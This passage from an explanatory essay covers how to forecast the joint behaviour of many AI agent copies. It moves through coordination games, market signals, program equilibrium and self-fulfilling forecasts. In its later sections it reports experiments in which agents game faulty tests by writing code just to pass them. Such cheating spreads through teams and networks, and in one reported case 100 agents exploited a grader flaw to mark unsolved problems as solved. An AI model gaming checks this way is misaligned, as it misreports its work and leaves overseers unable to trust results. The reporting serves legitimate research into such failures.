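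Running a copy may also leave out the feedback that arises when depositors look at the queue, react, and look again. If each agent runs copies that cannot look at anyone, the share in the example with σ = 0.2 rises from 55 per cent to 60 per cent and stops there. If those copies can run copies too, each further layer adds one step. The outcome then depends on the number of layers and on what the agents in the deepest layer do, and an insider who knows both can forecast it. If every copy runs another copy, there is no deepest layer and the calculation never ends.

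### Prices that show what others know

A market price can inform all the agents at once. Angeletos and Werning let agents trade an asset before they decide whether to attack a currency or a bank. Each trader has a private signal about θ with error σ. In their main example the asset pays θ, and the price turns out to be a public signal of θ with error

τ = rvσ²,

where r is the traders' aversion to risk and v measures random changes in the asset's supply. Halving the private error therefore cuts the price's error to a quarter, because traders with better information bet more heavily on it and so move the price closer to θ.

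Accurate private signals therefore no longer guarantee a single equilibrium, as they did when τ was fixed. If rv is 1, σ²/τ⁴ equals 1/σ⁶. This exceeds the limit of 2π when σ falls below about 0.74, and the market then has several equilibria. However, in a variant where traders are indifferent to risk but find large trades increasingly costly, very accurate private signals again leave only one equilibrium.

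If the asset instead pays less when the attack is larger, the price itself can take several values at the same θ. Each trader still has only one best choice given the price and its own signal. An observer who knows θ and sees the price can therefore forecast the attack, but one who knows everything except the price may be unable to forecast the price or the attack.

In another version, some agents move early, and the rest learn from a noisy public signal of what the early ones did. When the private and public signals both have a noise level of 0.5, Angeletos and Werning's conditions guarantee several equilibria if fewer than 55 per cent of agents move early, and a single equilibrium if more than 69 per cent do.

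They do not consider shared errors, but a price should matter even more for agents that share an error. Individual errors average out over many traders, while the shared error s does not, so the price reflects θ + s. Each copy can then tell roughly what the others have read, though it cannot separate s from θ. The price therefore gives the agents something close to a public signal, which an unseen shared error would not, but that signal may be wrong.

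### Programs that run each other

Computer scientists have a way to let two programs run each other without going on forever. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the researcher illustrates the problem with a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can keep 1 or give the other 3. Each gets 3 if both give and 1 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets 4. Keeping always earns a player 1 more than giving, so in the ordinary game both keep.

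Now each player submits a program that can read and run the other's program before choosing. One solution is a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and keeps otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can do better by switching to another program. But an extra space in one of the programs would make both keep, and two copies of a model would fail the test if their instructions differed by a word.

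A program could instead look at the other program's behavior, by running it and copying what it does. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having the program, with a small probability ε, give immediately without running the other.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each layer has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is 20 layers long on average. The program in the last layer gives, and each program above copies the one below it, so every program up to the top gives too and each player earns 3.

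A player who submits a program that always keeps does much worse. The opposing program gives with probability 0.05, and otherwise detects that its opponent keeps, so it keeps too. The player earns 1 + 0.05 × 3, or 1.15, on average. No other program earns more than 3 against Oesterheld's, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit it. The two programs can cooperate without matching word for word. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates with some programs that give only after finding a suitable mathematical proof about their opponent.

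However, two programs that always keep are also in equilibrium, because neither reacts to the other. There are many more equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if the programs can use the same random numbers, they can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to, which here means more than 1 each. For example, one player might always give while the other gives only half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. The first player accepts this because its opponent's program would punish it for keeping.

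An outside analyst who knows only that the players can run each other's programs therefore has more possible outcomes to choose from than before, but an analyst who has the programs can run them to see what happens. When two of Oesterheld's programs play each other, the number of layers varies from run to run, but both always give.

The method does not extend easily to more than two programs. If each program runs two others, new programs usually start faster than the random stops can end them. In the fund, each copy would have to run 29 others. To keep the number of running programs from growing on average, each copy would have to decide without running any others at least 97 per cent of the time. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by using the shared random numbers to fix the number of layers of simulation in advance, so that all programs in the same layer stop together. Without shared random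 numbers, their programs still work with more than two players but cannot sustain every outcome.

#### Watching a simulation together

The agents could also watch one simulation together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates both agents in their current situation and shows them the result before they choose. A single simulation does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have just watched one know that they are real and that nobody will react to their choice, so they keep.

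Things change if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on down, with a 1 per cent chance at each layer that the device does not run another. If simulated and real agents see exactly the same thing, an agent about to choose should assign a 1 per cent chance to being real. Suppose both agents give if everyone gave in every simulation they saw, and otherwise keep. An agent that keeps earns 4 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see it keep and keep too, so the real agents end up with 1 each. Keeping therefore earns an average of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.03, compared with 3 for giving.

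Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. As in repeated games, always keeping is still an equilibrium, and so are some unfair arrangements. For example, one agent might have to accept a bad deal whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. A forecaster would then need to know that number, which the device sets at random.

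All this depends on agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. An agent confident that it is real has no reason to give, even if its confidence is unjustified.

### Forecasts that reach the agents

If an observer publishes a forecast, agents can use it instead of running copies. In the fund example at θ = 0.55, a copy should leave if it expects more than 13 others to leave. Suppose an insider runs tests in which 16 of the 30 copies leave. If the insider keeps this result secret, it may be a good forecast. If the insider publishes it and the copies believe it, each expects at least 15 others to leave, so all 30 leave. If the published figure had been 12, all 30 would have stayed.

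A published forecast comes exactly true only if it says that nobody will leave or that everybody will. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, so a forecaster the copies trust can choose which outcome happens. A record of correct forecasts would not show whether the forecaster foresaw the runs or caused them.

When agents want to choose differently from one another, publishing a forecast of their choices can make it wrong. Suppose 1,000 copies each choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the less crowded route is faster. In test runs, 600 take the bridge. If the forecaster publishes this number and every copy responds by taking the tunnel, nobody takes the bridge and the forecast is off by 600. If only 100 copies, chosen at random, see the forecast and switch to the tunnel, about 540 still take the bridge and the forecast is off by about 60. The error is largest when all the agents read the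 forecast and react the same way.

A forecaster can try to allow for the agents' reaction by plotting the share of agents that will take an action against the share the forecaster announces. A forecast comes true where the two shares are equal. If the curve has no jumps, there is at least one such point. There is exactly one when the agents want to differ, because the curve slopes down, but there may be several when they want to match, because it slopes up.

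Trial and error may not find the forecast that comes true. Suppose a forecast of 50 per cent leads 50 per cent to take the bridge, and each percentage point added to the forecast lowers that share by two points, while each point subtracted raises it by two. Announcing 55 per cent then leads 40 per cent to take the bridge. If the next forecast is 40, 70 per cent take it, and if the one after that is 70, only 10 per cent do. A financial authority that repeatedly fed firms' answers back to their AI systems could have the same problem if the firms wanted to avoid selling at the same time. It would do better to measure the response across the full range of forecasts and announce the one that matches its own result, which is 50 per cent in the bridge example.

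### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work in teams often see one another's results, and what they see can change their behavior even when they aren't rewarded for matching. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong and failed every correct solution. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code just to pass it.

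Working alone, copies of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The table shows how much the cheating rate depended on what the copies saw. Its rows come from several experiments with slightly different instructions.

| What copies of GPT-5.6 Luna saw | Share who cheated |
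|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| No earlier work, but a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| One unmarked cheat among six teammates' submissions | 76% |
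| The same, with a warning from an honest teammate | 15% |

A tester who ran the copies only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals to other agents that cheating is allowed, and also shows them code that passes. Either effect would make an agent more likely to cheat when others have, so each cheat can lead to more, just as the queue outside the bank draws more people to join it.

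Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without any marks. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison alone does not prove that the neighbors caused the difference, because exposure to cheating neighbors was not random after the first round. The team experiments are stronger evidence because they varied only what agents saw.

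When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. That first 11 per cent was about 21 agents per network, but only six could see the planted cheater, so most of the early cheating must have started in some other way. Seeing honest agents fail may be one cause. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

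#### What a forecaster needs to know about the start

To forecast these networks, someone would have needed to know how often agents start cheating by themselves, as well as where the first cheat was. That rate depends on the task. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even though the networks were built the same way. The rate also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

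Earlier tasks may matter too. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the earlier problem cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. So the forecaster needs to know what earlier work is still in the agents' context.

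In a large group, it may matter less who starts. Suppose each agent has a 2 per cent chance of cheating in a given round without having seen another agent cheat. In a team of four, the chance that at least one agent cheats is about 8 per cent, so whether cheating starts in that round is a matter of luck. Among 256 agents, the chance is about 99.4 per cent.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a similar effect of group size in a different setting. Copies of one model met in random pairs, chose between two words, and earned points if their choices matched. The researchers measured how likely a copy was to choose each word after every possible recent history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. In small groups, early luck largely decided which word won. Above a certain size, groups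 that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A copy's first choice was a poor guide to the word its group settled on. When the words were "her" and "his", copies of four models from 2025 or earlier had nearly the same initial preferences, but groups of two models settled on "her" and groups of the other two on "his". A forecaster therefore has to measure how copies react to what they have seen, as well as what they choose first.

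*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured a similar reaction in groups of 20 to 500 agents, namely the chance that an agent adopts an opinion given how many others already hold it. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Measurements from a small group may therefore understate how much the starting majority matters in a large one.

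The start of a shared behavior is sometimes hard to foresee even with all this information, because it depends on a discovery. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37, and then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A method for exploiting the flaw spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Test runs might have shown how readily the agents would adopt such a method, but to forecast when it would spread, an observer would also have had to know about the flaw and when an agent would find it.
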